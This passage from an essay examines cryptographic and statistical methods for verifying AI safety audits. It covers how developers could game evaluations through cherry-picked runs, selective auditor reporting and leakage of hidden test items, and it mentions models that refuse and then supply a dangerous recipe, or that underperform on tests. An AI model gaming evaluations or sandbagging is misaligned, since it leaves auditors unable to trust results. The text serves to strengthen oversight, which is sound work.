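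Published rankings often ignore sampling error. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 comparisons between adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In 391 of them, the score gap was too small to support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better.

The margin grows if the auditor reuses hidden items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple argument for how fast. Suppose the items never leave the attested hardware, and the developer learns only whether each version passed. After $k$ such answers, the developer has seen one of at most $2^k$ possible sequences of results. If a version made without any of these answers would mislead the auditor with probability $\beta$, the next version does so with probability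 at most $2^k\beta$. Revealing only whether a version met the threshold, which protects the developer's record, therefore also limits how much the developer can learn about the auditor's test. By this argument, the margin for 10,000 items grows from 1.2 to 2.9 points after 20 answers, and would grow to 9.7 points if the developer learned the exact count each time.

### Choosing the best of many runs

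On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows by simulation that this can let a weaker family of models rank above a stronger one. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 variants before one release of Llama 4.

The earlier model with a 93% pass rate has a 9% chance of reaching 244 passes in a single run, but about a 92% chance of reaching it in the best of 27 independent attempts. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage. In Yang and Chen's illustrative scenarios, 27 variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. An auditor who sees only the winner cannot tell which figure applies. No proof would fail, because the winner's record does contain 244 passes.

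The developer can limit the problem by committing to the whole list of runs and proving an agreed property that covers all of them. For ten runs of the hazardous-request suite, the property could be that the combined total is at least 2,440 passes out of 2,560. The same model would reach that total only about once in a million audits. A linear functional commitment can prove the combined total as easily as a single count.

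The parties also need to agree on the property before anyone sees results. If the model has a 9% chance of reaching the pass mark in each of the four suites, it has about a 31% chance of reaching it in at least one. The developer could then present that suite as the important one.

A commitment to a list does not show that the list is complete. Yang and Chen make a similar point about leaderboards, where declaring the number of candidates does not prove that the number is correct. They suggest independent confirmation data as one remedy, which commit-sample-prove provides. Even if the developer picks the best of 27 variants on its own tests, the auditor's fresh items will still measure the chosen variant fairly.

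A developer could still choose which audits to report. It could hire five auditors and publish the one favourable result, or blame a technical fault whenever an audit goes badly and start again. Listing every audit in a public register when it begins would make this harder, provided that an audit with no published result counts as a failure. The register would not catch a developer who submits the same model under another company's name.

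### What correct answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer, but several answers together can reveal information that no single one does. Suppose the developer proves that the hazardous-request suite has 250 passes, and that the suite without item 7 also has 250. Item 7 must then be a failure, even though each count covers at least 255 items and looks harmless by itself.

Answers to threshold questions leak the count more slowly. A count between 0 and 256 has 257 possible values, and an auditor who starts with "at least 128?" can roughly halve the range with each question. Nine yes/no questions are enough to find the exact count. If the auditor already knows that the count is at least 244, only 13 values remain, and four more questions are enough.

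The list of failed items is more sensitive than the total, but an auditor who may ask for the number of failures in any group of items can recover it with few questions. The auditor asks about half of the suite, gets the count for the other half by subtraction, and keeps dividing only the groups that contain a failure. With six failures among 256 items, this takes at most 37 counts. The function keys described earlier leak in a similar way when auditors combine them.

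A rule that every question must cover a large group does not help, as item 7 shows. Someone could instead check each new question against all the earlier ones, but *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) argues that automatic tools cannot feasibly check every question and that a refusal can itself disclose something. Suppose the auditor asks for the number of passes among items 7 and 8. A count of 1 hides which item failed, while 0 or 2 exposes both results. If the developer refuses only when the count is 0 or 2, a refusal means the two results are the same, and in a suite with 250 passes they are very probably both passes.

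Refusals should therefore depend only on the question, not on the answer. An authority that issues opening keys meets this requirement automatically because it never receives the results. A developer knows the results, so its refusals can leak information about them. If it proves "at least 244" but declines to prove "at least 250", the auditor can guess that the result is below 250.

A cap on the number of questions is easier to enforce but hard to set. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019), which describes an attack on an Australian tool for statistical tables, notes that nobody knows exactly how many questions are safe if the noise does not depend on their number. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on auditing synthetic data, proves that even bounded audit questions can let someone reconstruct the labels the audit was supposed to protect. That attack requires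 knowing which records are in the audit, and an auditor who wrote the test items for an AI evaluation already knows this.

The safest limit on the auditor's questions is a complete list, fixed before the test, that both sides have checked for what the answers reveal together. But the auditor then cannot follow up on the answers. Twelve failures spread evenly over many subjects should lead to quite different questions from twelve failures on nerve agents, yet the auditor would have to ask the same ones in both cases.

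Adding noise to answers allows more questions but makes each answer less accurate. NIST's *Counting Queries* explains that the noise needed to hide one record does not grow with the size of the group, so it is negligible in a large count but can make a small one useless.

Answering several questions about the same items requires more noise. McKenna's *Workloads of Counting Queries* uses the example of 30 overlapping questions about age, such as how many people are 16 or over and how many are 18 or over. An auditor might similarly ask for the number of passes at or above each of 30 severity levels. Dividing the privacy budget equally among the questions multiplies the noise in each answer by 30. Counting each level separately and adding the noisy counts multiplies it by at most about $\sqrt{30}$, and choosing the questions more carefully reduces it further. With $\varepsilon$, here the privacy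 parameter of differential privacy, set to 1, the standard deviation is about 42 passes for the first method and up to 8 for the second. Both are far too large for a suite where 12 failures separate a perfect score from the pass mark. On a suite of 10,000 items, 42 passes is only 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the sampling margin.

Whoever adds the noise can also bias the count and attribute the error to the noise, as with the forged DyNo keys described earlier. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) shows how to prevent this by building the noise from coin flips that neither side controls.

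1. The developer commits to a list of secret bits and proves that each one is 0 or 1.
2. For each bit, the developer and auditor jointly flip a public coin. Both commit to a random number before either reveals it, so neither can steer the result.
3. Wherever the coin shows 1, the developer reverses the secret bit. The auditor makes the same change to the commitments without learning the bits.
4. The developer opens only the sum of the pass count and the resulting bits.

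The auditor subtracts the average noise from this sum but cannot remove the actual noise, which the developer could not choose. The noise makes the result less accurate. By the paper's general bound, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$ (here the small allowance in differential privacy) require about 760 coin flips, whose total has a standard deviation of nearly 14. For 256 items, a yes/no answer without noise seems better, as long as the auditor can manage with very few such answers.

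### A true property of an unsafe model

An auditor may ask about the wrong property even with fresh items, a large sample and a complete list of runs. A model could help with all 12 requests about nerve agents, refuse the other 244, and still pass. The pass mark also counts every failure equally, although one detailed answer might do more harm than 11 vague ones.

A pass rate is also an odd measure of safety against deliberate misuse, because it describes a single request drawn at random and an attacker can keep trying. If each request has an independent 4.7% chance of getting dangerous help, an attacker who sends 50 requests has about a 91% chance of getting it at least once.

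The parties can agree on better properties, such as no failures among the 40 most serious items or a separate pass mark for each subject, but they have to think of them in advance. Somebody reading the transcripts might notice that the model refuses in its first sentence and then gives the recipe anyway, or that the grader marked an evasive half-answer as a refusal. An auditor who receives only $f(x) = 1$ cannot see either problem. The secrecy that protects the developer also prevents these chance discoveries, which often show auditors what they should have asked.

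The main argument for wider access is that Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability but the evaluation misses it. Evaluators who know a company's internal results and methods can spot its blind spots and badly chosen thresholds. By reading a model's written reasoning, they can better tell whether it is unable to do a task, refusing or underperforming. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model and rerun those that give strange results. They can do none of this if they see only a property agreed beforehand. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks with measures routine in other industries, including temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and staff screening.

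Defenders of selective disclosure can reply that it supplements such access. Charnock and colleagues themselves treat zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware as ways to deepen access, once these tools become more efficient and easier to run. For example, an auditor could bring its own program for analysing the weights, run it on attested hardware, and take away only the agreed output. Proofs can also apply what an inspection finds to later versions. A team with wide access might find that one version's failures cluster in a single language. The developer and auditor could then agree on a pass mark for fresh requests in that language, and the developer could prove that each later version meets it, even to customers and foreign regulators who will never see a transcript.

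The reply is good only if the inspection takes place. A proof costs the developer less than a visit and exposes much less, so a company under pressure to accept outside scrutiny has a reason to offer only the proof. Reuel and colleagues, who want verifiable audits, also warn against relying solely on technical fixes for complex social problems. A regulator that accepts proofs could guard against this by requiring that people with wide access choose the properties to be proved and revise them whenever the model changes substantially.
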